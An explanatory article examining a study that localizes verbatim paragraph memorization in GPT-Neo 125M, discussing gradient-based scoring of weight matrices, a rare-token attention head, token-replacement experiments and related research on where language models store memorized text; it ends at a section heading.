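# Localizing paragraph memorization in language models and unlearning it

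## What the study counted as a memorized paragraph

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and they can reproduce some of that writing word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. Given the opening of a passage from the training data, the model continues with the exact words of the original, sometimes for a sentence and sometimes for pages. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must encode those words in some form, because the model has no other source for them. It is much less clear whether the words are stored in any particular place in the weights. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied that question in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, posted on 28 March 2024.

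Niklas Stoehr of ETH Zürich did the work as a research intern at Google, with Mitchell Gordon, Chiyuan Zhang and Owen Lewis of Google as co-authors. They compared what happens inside one small model, GPT-Neo 125M, on passages it could recite and on passages it could not. Memorization involved many parts of the network, but recited passages produced relatively more activity in the lower layers, and one component near the bottom attended mostly to rare words. Further training of 0.1% of the weights stopped much of the recitation. All of these results depend on which passages the study counted as memorized.

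Memorization matters for privacy and copyright because a model can reveal personal details from its training data or reproduce protected text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce nearly the whole book from the first few words of chapter one. Cooper and colleagues add that a court could treat such a model as an infringing copy, and that courts can order infringing copies destroyed. If a passage is stored in a few weights that someone can find, a developer might remove it and keep the rest of the model, but removing a passage stored throughout the network is likely to damage other things.

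### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prefix, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Under greedy decoding, the model appends the most probable token to the text and repeats the process. Because no token is chosen at random, the same prefix always yields the same continuation.

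GPT-Neo is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. One of the two parts of each layer is attention, which moves information between token positions using several heads in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at every position so far into a key. The inner products of the query with the keys, rescaled to sum to one, determine how much weight the head gives each position. The value matrix determines what information the head takes from each position, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture back into the vector at the current position.

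The other part of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. It processes each position separately, using one input matrix and one output matrix with a simple nonlinear function between them.

GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each layer has 48 attention matrices and 2 MLP matrices, so Stoehr and colleagues searched 600 matrices in total.

Their main tool is the gradient. During training, a loss measures how badly the model predicts the text in front of it. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if someone nudged that weight slightly, and training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can compute the same quantity on a finished model without changing anything. A weight with a large gradient on some passage is one to which the prediction of that passage is sensitive. (Being sensitive to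 a weight is not quite the same as being stored in it.)

### GPT-Neo 125M and the Pile

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, built GPT-Neo as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained it on the Pile, a public dataset of 825 gigabytes of English text and code from 22 sources. The public data matters as much here as the open weights, because researchers can call a passage memorized only if they know it was in the training data, and outsiders do not know this for most models.

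GPT-Neo comes in four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the larger ones memorize more. On passages of 1,000 tokens drawn at random from the Pile, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model trained on different data, reproduced them 2% of the time. The smallest GPT-Neo therefore still memorizes a good deal, and Stoehr and colleagues preferred it because individual weights are easier to inspect and plot in a small network. They argue that the methods would carry over to any model with open weights, though the findings might not.

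### Exact match and negative log-likelihood

A "paragraph" here is any run of 100 tokens, wherever it begins or ends. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the last 50 are the continuation. The authors feed the model the prefix, have it generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and compare those tokens with the original continuation.

Exact match (EM) is the number of tokens that agree before the first mismatch, so it runs from 0 to 50. Suppose the original goes on "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat sat in the mat", with each word a single token. The EM is 3 because the count stops at "in", even though five of the six tokens agree. A continuation can therefore have a low EM even if it has only one early error and otherwise matches the original.

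The second measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), ignores what the model writes and looks at the probabilities it gives to the true tokens:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The average negative log-likelihood measures how low a probability the model assigns to the tokens of the true continuation. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The authors later compute gradients of this same loss.

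The two measures mostly agree, but they can differ. Among the examples that Stoehr and colleagues print, a trademark notice from Major League Baseball has an NLL of 0.259, and a newsletter sign-up about Washington politics has an NLL of 1.074. With natural logarithms, those correspond to typical probabilities of about 77% and 34% per token. Both paragraphs still have an EM of 50, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. If the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would produce the full newsletter continuation less than once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The study therefore counts a paragraph as memorized if the model reproduces it under greedy decoding, even if an ordinary user might never see it.

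### From the Pile to 442 paragraphs

The paragraphs came from a subset of the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had prepared. They had drawn one uniform sample and one balanced by repetition. For the balanced sample, they took 1,000 sequences of each length from each of many frequency bands, so passages occurring 6 to 8 times in the Pile got the same weight as passages occurring 724 to 861 times. Stoehr and colleagues say only that their paragraphs were randomly sampled, but the most frequent one occurs 40,382 times. This suggests that they used the balanced sample, since Carlini and colleagues expected a uniform sample to contain almost no passages repeated that often. If so, the share of memorized paragraphs in the set is a poor estimate of the share in the Pile as a whole.

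The authors then applied two filters. They dropped every paragraph containing one of ten over-represented keywords, among them "license", "copyright", "software", "href" and "TripAdvisor". They also dropped paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, which removed text that was mostly white space. The keyword filter excluded some of the most thoroughly memorized material in the Pile, since Carlini and colleagues found that all four sizes of GPT-Neo reproduced open-source licences, among other texts, from memory.

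After filtering, 13,450 paragraphs remained. The model recited 442 of them, about 3.3%, in full (EM = 50), and the authors counted these as memorized. They counted the 12,422 with an EM between 0 and 10 as non-memorized. The remaining 586 belong to neither set. The authors admit that the cutoff of 10 is a judgment call, but point out that paragraphs with an EM of 10 or less form their own visible cluster. They decided against splitting on NLL because that would have favoured computer code even more.

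Code is still prominent among the five memorized paragraphs that the authors print as representative. Two are fragments of web pages, a script and the table layout of a navigation bar. Two are newsletter sign-up forms, from *Time* and *The Nation*, and the fifth is the baseball notice. All five are boilerplate, the sort of text that websites repeat on many pages.

The paper's numbers are inconsistent in three places. It gives the size of the subset before filtering as 10,000 unique paragraphs, which is fewer than the 13,450 left after filtering. Carlini and colleagues collected some 50,000 sequences for each passage length, so 13,450 is possible and 10,000 is probably the error. The text also says the two sets together make up all 13,450 paragraphs, which leaves no room for the 586. Finally, a caption in the appendix gives the non-memorized range as 0 to 50, which would include the memorized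 paragraphs; 50 is presumably a misprint for 10. The paper defines the 442 the same way throughout, so these inconsistencies don't affect them.

### Reciting and guessing

A harder problem is that a model can match a text exactly without having memorized it. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that Pythia 6.9B, another open model trained on the Pile, correctly continues a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data. An earlier checkpoint, saved before training reached that list, produces the same continuation, so the match isn't evidence that the model memorized the list from a single exposure.

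Carlini and colleagues ran GPT-2 on their balanced sample as a control. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. They also found that the share completed falls by about 19 percentage points when the model is ten times smaller, so the 125M model should complete roughly 20% of that sample. A quarter or more of what it completes could therefore be text that any decent model would get right. This estimate is crude, and the filter against repeated tokens must have lowered the figure for the 442 paragraphs, though hardly to zero.

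Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this more directly. They trained models from scratch, collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete, deleted exact copies of those sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40% of them. When the researchers searched the data for a few of the sequences that the new models could still complete, they found near-duplicates every time. When they deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the models still completed about 1%, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So most of the apparent guessing was memorization of slightly different copies.

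Longer continuations also make a match better evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B with similar passages written after that data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which served as the false-positive floor. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage it reproduced turned out to have been in the training data. These results support the 50-token standard well for encyclopedia prose but less well for web-page code, where syntax determines much of what comes next. Stoehr and colleagues expressly excluded comparisons with text from outside the training data from their study.

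In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to sort memorized text into three kinds, using passages of 64 tokens, half prefix and half continuation. Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data. Reconstruction covers passages that follow a repeating or counting template, which a model could complete without ever having seen them. Recollection covers the rest.

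Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, asked whether these kinds correspond to anything inside the model. They trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from the model's attention patterns alone, which should be easy if the categories reflect different mechanisms. With the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, plus one for non-memorized text, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) on the worst category was 64.7%. With only guess, recall and non-memorized as categories, it was 89.0%. Here a memorized passage counts as a guess if it follows a template or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the prefix, and as recall otherwise. Fewer categories make the task easier, but the gap remains after they correct for that. The overlap rule adds little, since a version with only the template rule scored 87.7%.

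One of the printed paragraphs, a sign-up form from *The Nation*, is a borderline case. It begins by inviting readers to get "three actions in your inbox every week". The same invitation starts again at the end of the prefix and breaks off just before "three". The model can therefore copy the start of the continuation from earlier in the prefix, but copying is not enough to produce the rest of the 50 tokens.

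Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the dataset Stoehr and colleagues released is code snippets. In their own experiments, guessed passages depend mainly on a model's lower layers and recalled ones on its upper layers. They conclude that the finding about GPT-Neo's low-layer attention head holds for predictable text but probably does not extend to every form of memorization. This inference has gaps, because a code snippet is not automatically a guess under their own rule, and their evidence comes from attention in Pythia models at least twenty times the size of GPT-Neo 125M. Still, with so much code in the dataset, some of what looks like memorization in the lower layers may reflect syntax instead.

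## Which weights react most to memorized paragraphs

Stoehr and colleagues scored each of the model's 600 matrices by how sensitive the loss on a paragraph is to changes in that matrix, then compared the scores for 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized paragraphs. The lower layers accounted for a larger share of the total sensitivity on memorized paragraphs. This alone doesn't show that the lower layers store the words. Other researchers have tested where models store text, and how well methods can locate it, by planting texts, comparing twin models and deleting weights.

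### Scoring 600 matrices

The procedure begins with the NLL of a paragraph's last 50 tokens. The authors compute the gradient of this loss for every weight and drop its sign, since they care how strongly the loss reacts and not in which direction. Within each matrix they keep only the largest value:

$$\mathrm{score}_{l,c} = \max_{d}\left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

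Here $l$ is one of the 12 layers, $c$ is one of the 50 matrices in that layer, and $d$ indexes the individual weights in that matrix. Averaging the scores separately over the 50 memorized and the 50 non-memorized paragraphs gives two 12-by-50 grids.

A matrix's score on a paragraph is its largest absolute gradient, so it measures the most sensitive single weight rather than the matrix as a whole. Suppose a matrix has four weights, with gradients of 0.02, −0.30, 0.01 and 0.04 on some paragraph. Its score is 0.30. If it scores 0.10 on a second paragraph, its average over the two is 0.20. Another matrix whose four gradients on the first paragraph are all 0.15 scores only 0.15, even though its absolute gradients add up to 0.60 and those of the first matrix to 0.37.

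A maximum also tends to be higher for larger matrices, because more weights mean more chances of an extreme value. GPT-Neo 125M represents each position by 768 numbers, and each attention head works with 64, so one head's value matrix has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. An MLP matrix connects 768 numbers to 3,072, so it has 2,359,296 weights, 48 times as many. If all the gradients came from the same bell curve, the largest one in the MLP matrix would on average be nearly a fifth larger than the largest in the value matrix. The gap would be wider if extreme values were more common than in a bell curve.

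The value matrix of head L1H2 (attention head 2 in layer 1, both counted from zero), which attends mainly to rare tokens, stands out most. It also ranks first in the gradients of the contrastive objective used for unlearning. The matrix is small, and the scoring rule disadvantages small matrices, so the rule can't explain why this one stands out.

### A larger share in the lower layers

Overall, the gradients are larger for non-memorized paragraphs. This is expected, because the gradient at the model's output depends on how wrong the prediction was. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score is the token's predicted probability minus 1, which is −0.23 for a token predicted at 77% and −0.95 for one predicted at 5%. Gradients further back in the network scale with these errors, so text that the model predicts well produces small gradients nearly everywhere.

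Memorized paragraphs have more of their gradient in the lower layers, in both the attention and the MLP matrices, while non-memorized paragraphs have more of it in the higher layers.

Stoehr and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that memorized paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorized ones. In a figure caption, they associate memorized paragraphs with lower absolute gradients in those layers. Both can't be true of absolute sizes, but they are mostly compatible if the abstract refers to the lower layers' share of the total gradient. For example, if memorized paragraphs had 3 units of gradient in the lower layers and 1 in the upper, and non-memorized ones had 4 and 6, the memorized paragraphs would have less gradient in the lower layers, but it would be three quarters of their total instead of two fifths. An appendix caption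 supports this reading: it describes memorized paragraphs as having less gradient overall, with the lower layers tending to be higher.

The appendix also includes the partly memorized paragraphs that belong to neither main set. It sorts paragraphs into four bands, with an EM of 0 to 10, 11 to 29, 30 to 49, and 50, and the gradient pattern changes smoothly from one band to the next. Nothing suggests that a separate mechanism switches on once a paragraph is fully memorized. The layer pattern doesn't depend on taking the maximum gradient in each attention and MLP block, since these plots sum the absolute gradients instead.

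### Sensitivity without storage

A weight can have a large gradient without storing any of the memorized text. Higher layers depend on the output of lower ones, so changing a weight in a low layer could disrupt the model's recitation of a paragraph even if the text is stored elsewhere.

A weight can also be essential and have a gradient of zero. If the model gave every correct token of a paragraph a probability of 1, the loss would be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero in all 600 matrices, even though the model would have to store the paragraph somewhere. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much gradients explain. They also note that activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another, points to other components.

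One way to test a localization method is to train a text into known weights and check whether the method finds them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built the INJ benchmark to do this. They took 156 sentences that the models had not seen in training, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked a small random set of neurons in the MLP blocks, where a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers between the two MLP matrices. They trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence, then tested whether five localization methods could identify the neurons.

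When the researchers used 0.1% of the neurons and let each method select 0.5%, random guessing found 0.5% of the neurons they had used. The best method, Hard Concrete, found 82.3% of them in Pythia 6.9B. It learns to switch off as many neurons as it can while keeping the recitation intact. Integrated gradients, the closest of the five methods to the score used on GPT-Neo, found 39.6%. It adds up gradients as a neuron's activity rises from zero to its actual value.

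Integrated gradients did much better in the smallest model, GPT-2 124M, which is about the size of GPT-Neo 125M, and found 84.8% there. But when the sentence occupied 1% of the neurons and the method could select only 1%, it found 20.5%. So gradients do carry information about where a text is stored, but they can miss most of it. The test doesn't cover the value matrix of L1H2, since Chang and colleagues put their sentences only into MLP blocks.

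### Where training puts a new text

The INJ benchmark fixes which weights store the text, whereas ordinary training can store it in any of them. To study ordinary training, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint and continued training both on the model's original data. The treatment copy was also trained at regular intervals on a few new sequences from documents published after the Pile's cutoff, while the control copy was not. Any difference between the two should come almost entirely from those sequences.

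The researchers then gave both twins a prefix that the treatment twin had learned to continue, and copied internal values from the treatment twin into the control. They did this in a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, on about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences. The control predicted a quarter of these tokens correctly without the copied values, so the researchers excluded them.

For each MLP block, they measured how often the control produced the memorized token under three conditions. In the first, the block received nothing from the treatment twin ($p_{\text{none}}$). In the second, it received the treatment twin's input but processed it with the control's own weights ($p_{\text{in}}$). In the third, the control received the finished output of the treatment twin's block ($p_{\text{out}}$). They combined the three rates into a ratio:

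$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the three rates were 10%, 30% and 50%, $R$ would be 50%, meaning that weights never trained on the text would have half the effect of the treatment twin's weights. The researchers calculated the same ratio for attention.

In most layers, $R$ was above 50% for both attention and MLP blocks, so the model processes memorized text largely with computations it had already learned for language in general. The exceptions were the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, where $R$ was around 30%. Huang and colleagues think these blocks probably store memorized information. All are in the lower half of the network, which is consistent with the gradients in GPT-Neo.

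They nevertheless reject the idea that a text is stored in specific weights. Even in those four blocks, the control's own weights account for nearly a third of the effect. The swaps also got the control to produce only the next one or two memorized tokens, and the success rate for four in a row was close to zero.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze all the attention weights and trained only the MLP weights. When a new sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized about 40 tokens of it, roughly 80% of what it memorized when all the weights were trained. When the sequence appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, the model failed to memorize it this way. They conclude that memorization requires changes in the MLP weights but can largely reuse existing attention. (There are also only half as many attention weights as MLP weights, so they can store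 less.) A head such as L1H2 could therefore be important for recitation without containing any of the text, if it does a general job that recitation relies on.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at the training process itself. Their method splits the change in the loss on a passage, at a given training step, into contributions from different training texts and different groups of weights. Each contribution has the form

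$$I = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the step, and $u$ is the part of the weight change that comes from a particular text. A contribution is large if the loss is sensitive, the weights move far, and they move in a direction that helps. When $u$ comes from the passage itself, the authors call the cosine "self alignment". In Pythia 1B it was about 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data and about 0.18 for non-memorized ones.

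Weights across the whole model influenced the loss on memorized passages, but the loss was most sensitive to those in the lower layers, where self alignment was also highest. The MLP matrices had the strongest self alignment, about twice that of non-memorized passages, although the attention matrices also exceeded their controls. Later training also undid the most learning in the lower layers. In layers 0 to 3, updates from other data worked against the frequently repeated passages, which may be why memorizing them takes so many repetitions.

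Dentan and colleagues attributed the low-layer finding in GPT-Neo to the syntax of code, but Eichin and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering out code and repeating sequences. Code may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-Neo. However, Eichin and colleagues used only 32 passages of each kind, and they had to simulate training steps because nobody had released the optimizer's records for Pythia. Their simulation left out the optimizer's momentum term and estimated another term.

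### Deleting the weights

If particular weights hold a passage, removing them should erase that passage and leave others intact. Chang and colleagues tested this with a second benchmark, DEL, on text that models had memorized during ordinary training. No one knows where a model stores such text, so they switched off the neurons each method identified and measured what the model forgot.

In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons in each layer that Hard Concrete ranked highest lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and 14.7 points on other memorized passages. With integrated gradients, the losses were 32.3 and 4.9 points. Switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons these methods found therefore affected other memorized passages too, but much less than the target.

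The side effects tended to fall on related texts. In GPT-2 XL, erasing one mailing address damaged other addresses, and lines from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible tended to be lost together. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could isolate one passage perfectly.

They also found that in GPT-2 XL, removing a fixed number of neurons from a single layer usually erased less of the target passage than removing the same number from across the network. The bottom layer was the exception, but removing neurons there also badly damaged the other memorized passages, perhaps because that layer does basic processing that all text needs. This could explain part of the gradient in GPT-Neo's lower layers, but it doesn't obviously explain why those layers have a larger share of the gradient for memorized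 paragraphs.

Eichin and colleagues needed to remove far less. They added up each weight's influence on 64 memorized passages over training and set the most influential weights to zero. They left out the token embeddings, where zeroing weights damaged the model's general predictions as fast as its memorization. In Pythia 1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the internal weights (about 16,000 of 800 million) stopped the recitation and raised the loss on non-memorized passages by less than 0.1.

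The researchers chose which weights to delete using all 64 passages together and tested the deletion on those same passages, so they may have found a step that all recitation shares instead of the place where each text is stored. Although self alignment was strongest in the MLP matrices, most of the deleted weights were in attention layers, and in models of up to a billion parameters, deleting a single head was enough to stop most recitation. It seems more likely that the deletion blocked retrieval of the text than erased it, but the test can't distinguish between the two. A passage also counts as gone if the model gets even one of its 32 continuation tokens wrong.

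### The case for the upper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time, so that no position in that layer could use information from earlier tokens, and left the MLP blocks unchanged. Their six models included two larger members of the GPT-Neo family, so a difference between model families is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

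In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing attention in a single layer from the last quarter sharply reduced recitation and barely changed scores on general benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models, but bypassing attention in a whole quarter of the layers brought exact recitation close to zero in every model. Bypassing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization.

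But bypassing the early layers also stopped recitation. It reduced the model to guessing on the benchmarks too, so it is impossible to tell whether those layers held memorized text. The experiment shows that interfering with the upper layers can disrupt recitation without wrecking the model, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the text is stored there. A small disturbance near the output may be enough to change one token and end the verbatim match.

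A similar objection applies to the layer result of Dentan and colleagues. In Pythia 12B, the attention patterns that marked a passage as recalled were strongest in the final layer, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. The patterns that marked a guess peaked around layer 6 and often linked repeated phrases in the prefix and the continuation. Dentan and colleagues call their method indirect because it finds the layers whose attention best distinguishes the categories. They did not disable those layers to test the effect. They also ignored the MLP blocks, where Huang and colleagues found that the essential changes occur.

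The lower and upper layers may have different roles. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) tested this by converting the vectors at each layer directly into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probability of the next token rose slowly, then jumped in the later layers for both memorized and non-memorized text, so the jump seems to be part of producing any output. But memorized tokens reached much higher probabilities well before the final layer, often more than 0.5 above non-memorized ones. Adding noise severely disrupted the early layers, and the later ones partly recovered.

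The paper's hypothesis is that early layers prepare an exact recitation and later layers turn it into output. If so, a researcher could stop recitation in either the early or the later layers, and the gradients in GPT-Neo would reflect the early layers' preparation. This remains a hypothesis because layer-by-layer probabilities can be used to find where an answer becomes visible, but not which weights supplied it.

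## Rare tokens and the attention head that attends to them

Stoehr and colleagues changed the tokens in a prefix one at a time to find which ones determine the passage the model recites. They found that a few distinctive words often matter far more than the rest. Head L1H2, whose value matrix had the most conspicuous gradients, attends mostly to such words. The researchers suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by its rare words, but they did not test this, and they report no experiment in which they switched the head off.

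### Replacing one token at a time

"Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" tests 50 altered prefixes for each paragraph, each with a single token replaced by a random token from the vocabulary. The model then continues each prefix by greedy decoding, and the paper records how far the EM falls.

The main example is the newsletter about Washington politics. Its prefix asks the reader to "enter a valid email address" and ends with "promotional offers via email from". The model normally continues with "TIME" and the rest of the sign-up notice. Replacing the first "email", the 30th of the prefix's 50 tokens, lowered the EM by 45, even though that word is 20 tokens before the continuation. The model still got the first five tokens right, then departed from the original text.

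The paper also includes an altered continuation for each of its five sample paragraphs. The newsletter's begins with part of a web address and then describes the D.C. Brief as "a weekly newsletter focused on the latest news and information" from the Washington area. It differs from the original at the first token, so it probably comes from a different replacement than the one that left five tokens intact. The paper describes such continuations as mostly valid paraphrases. That is fair for the newsletter but generous for the baseball notice, which turns into a garbled passage about the logo of "the Koehlers" and ends with "Yamaha".

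The EM can be misleading here, as the sign-up form from *The Nation* shows. In the altered version, "three actions in your inbox every week" becomes "03 in your inbox every week", and the rest of the printed text matches the original. The EM is 0 even though the model reproduced nearly all of the paragraph. The "03" is probably the random token. If that token replaced a word in the prefix's own copy of the invitation, the model may have copied it from there.

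Averaged over 50 paragraphs of each kind, replacing one token lowered the EM by 12.19 for memorized paragraphs and by 33.12 for non-memorized ones. Tokens near the end of the prefix had more effect than early ones. (The second figure only makes sense if the authors compared the new continuation with what the model had written before the change. A non-memorized paragraph matches the true text for at most 10 tokens, so it couldn't lose 33.)

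Stoehr and colleagues take the difference as a hint that memorized paragraphs are more firmly "baked" into the model, whereas other text can change to an equally likely wording. But the model's greater confidence in memorized text might be enough to explain the difference. Greedy decoding changes its output only when another token becomes more probable than the top one, and the top token has a much larger lead in memorized text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured this lead in GPT-2 XL as the difference between the two highest logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. It averaged 7.68 on memorized passages and 2.02 on others. A lead of 7.68 makes the top token more than 2,000 times as probable as the second, while a lead of 2.02 makes it about 7.5 times as probable. Showing that memorization itself adds robustness would require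 a comparison with non-memorized text that the model predicts just as confidently.

Each replacement also removes one word and adds another. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so the added word will often be the most unusual one in the prefix. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's continuation went wrong because "email" was missing or because the unusual replacement interfered.

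### What head L1H2 attends to

The gradients that singled out L1H2 were for weights, which are the same at every position, so they couldn't show which tokens mattered to the head. To find this out, "Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" computes gradients for activations, the intermediate values that the model calculates while processing a particular text. As with the weights, it keeps the largest absolute gradient in each component, but separately for every token position. A large score means that a small change in what the head takes from that token would noticeably change the loss on the continuation.

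In the newsletter, the value vectors of L1H2 have high scores at "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Most other heads in the layer show the opposite pattern, with high scores at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop.

"Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" then examines the attention weights from the point where the model produces its first new token ("TIME") back over the prefix. L1H2 again attends more to "Washington", "Subscribe", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 of the same layer attend more to punctuation and common function words. The heads of layer 2 behave quite differently, so this division between heads doesn't hold throughout the network.

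One newsletter is weak evidence, so "Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" tests many paragraphs. The paper counts how often each of the 34,562 distinct tokens in its corpus occurs, then ranks the 50 prefix tokens of every paragraph from rarest (rank 0) to most frequent (rank 49). Tokens with equal counts share a rank. For each head in layer 1, the paper adds up the attention to each rank.

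In an invented example, five tokens from the newsletter have these counts in the corpus: "Subscribe" 60, "Washington" 150, "email" 400, "of" 30,000 and the full stop 50,000. Their ranks, from rarest to most common, are 0 to 4. If a head gives them attention weights of 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, the correlation between rank and attention is −0.94, so attention falls almost steadily as tokens become more common.

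"Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" reports a correlation of −0.97 between the attention of head L1H2 and corpus frequency, the strongest preference for rare tokens of any head in the layer. But the correlation is computed on attention summed over many paragraphs, which smooths out their irregularities. Suppose that tokens ranked 0, 1 and 2, from rarest to most frequent, receive attention of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in one paragraph and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in another. The correlations with rank are only −0.60 and −0.40, but the totals of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 have a correlation of −0.99. The reported figure therefore establishes a reliable tendency over many paragraphs, but not that rarity almost fully determines where the head attends in any one of them.

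The tendency also seems moderate. Stoehr and colleagues label the totals in their plot as covering 1,000 paragraphs, although in the text they mention every paragraph in the corpus. With 1,000 paragraphs and 50 ranks, a head that attended to everything equally would give each rank a total of about 20. The plot's colour scale ends between 50 and 60, so even the rarest tokens get at most about three times an equal share.

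The test also did not separate memorized paragraphs from the rest, which is a bigger problem for the link to memorization. The model recites only 3.3% of the corpus, so the result mostly describes text that it hasn't memorized. It shows that L1H2 is a rare-token head. Such a head would be useful for almost any text, since words like "Washington" and "Subscribe" help predict what comes next much more than "of" does. The paper calls L1H2 a memorization head, but that label would need evidence that the head behaves differently on memorized paragraphs, or that removing it hurts recitation more than ordinary prediction.

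### A signature made of rare words

Stoehr and colleagues hypothesize that the model might use the head to compute a signature of each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words", ignoring their order, and then use the signature to look up the paragraph among those it saw in training. For example, "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" might together be enough to identify this one newsletter in the Pile.

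The paper's own example fits this idea badly. The word "email" occurs twice in the newsletter's prefix, at positions 30 and 49, so the bag would still contain it after the first occurrence is replaced. Either the word's position matters, which a bag ignores, or the random replacement disrupted the signature.

Huang and colleagues tested how much recited text depends on its prefix, using sequences that they had further trained Pythia 160M to recite. During recitation, they replaced the vector at one prefix position in one layer with the vector from an unrelated passage. If no such replacement, at any position or layer, changed the model's next token, they concluded that the token did not depend on the prefix.

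Many recited tokens did not depend on the prefix, and the share that did fell as the recitation went on. The independent tokens often followed from grammar, as when a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket or an object on its verb. The model may therefore have memorized only some of the tokens and filled in the others as it would in any text. But when a sequence had no clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens. This supports a role for rare tokens, at least in such sequences.

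These results don't rule out a signature, because the researchers replaced one position at a time, and a signature made of several words might survive the loss of one. The model can also use the part of the passage it has already recited to predict later tokens, so it may have memorized them without relying on the original prefix.

The same study shows that a model can sometimes recite a passage without being given its exact rare words. Pythia 6.9B can recite the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, in which Mr and Mrs Dursley are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". It still produced that ending when Huang and colleagues changed the couple's name to Slytherin and their house number to twenty-one, but not when they kept the names and changed "proud" to "glad". A lookup based on rare words should have failed after the first change and survived the second, although these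 are a few selected prompts and not a measurement. In the vector-swapping experiment, most dependencies on the prefix also involved the middle layers, where the vectors encode more abstract features than which word is present.

Shuffled text provides another test of whether rare combinations of tokens serve as identifiers. If they do, shuffled text should be at least as easy to memorize as normal text, because it has the same rare words and is unlike anything else in the training data. Huang and colleagues planted 100 sequences and a shuffled copy of each, and tested three checkpoints of each of two Pythia models. The models memorized longer stretches of the normal text at every checkpoint except the 2.8B model's after 10,000 training steps. After a single exposure in batches of 128, Pythia 6.9B memorized at most about 12 tokens of normal text and about 5 of shuffled text.

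This counts against the idea that recitation is only looking up a text by an identifier. It is weaker evidence against the signature itself, because a model could find both versions equally well and still recite less of the shuffled one. Shuffled text is much harder to store because grammar doesn't help to predict any of it.

### Looking for the effect of a single head

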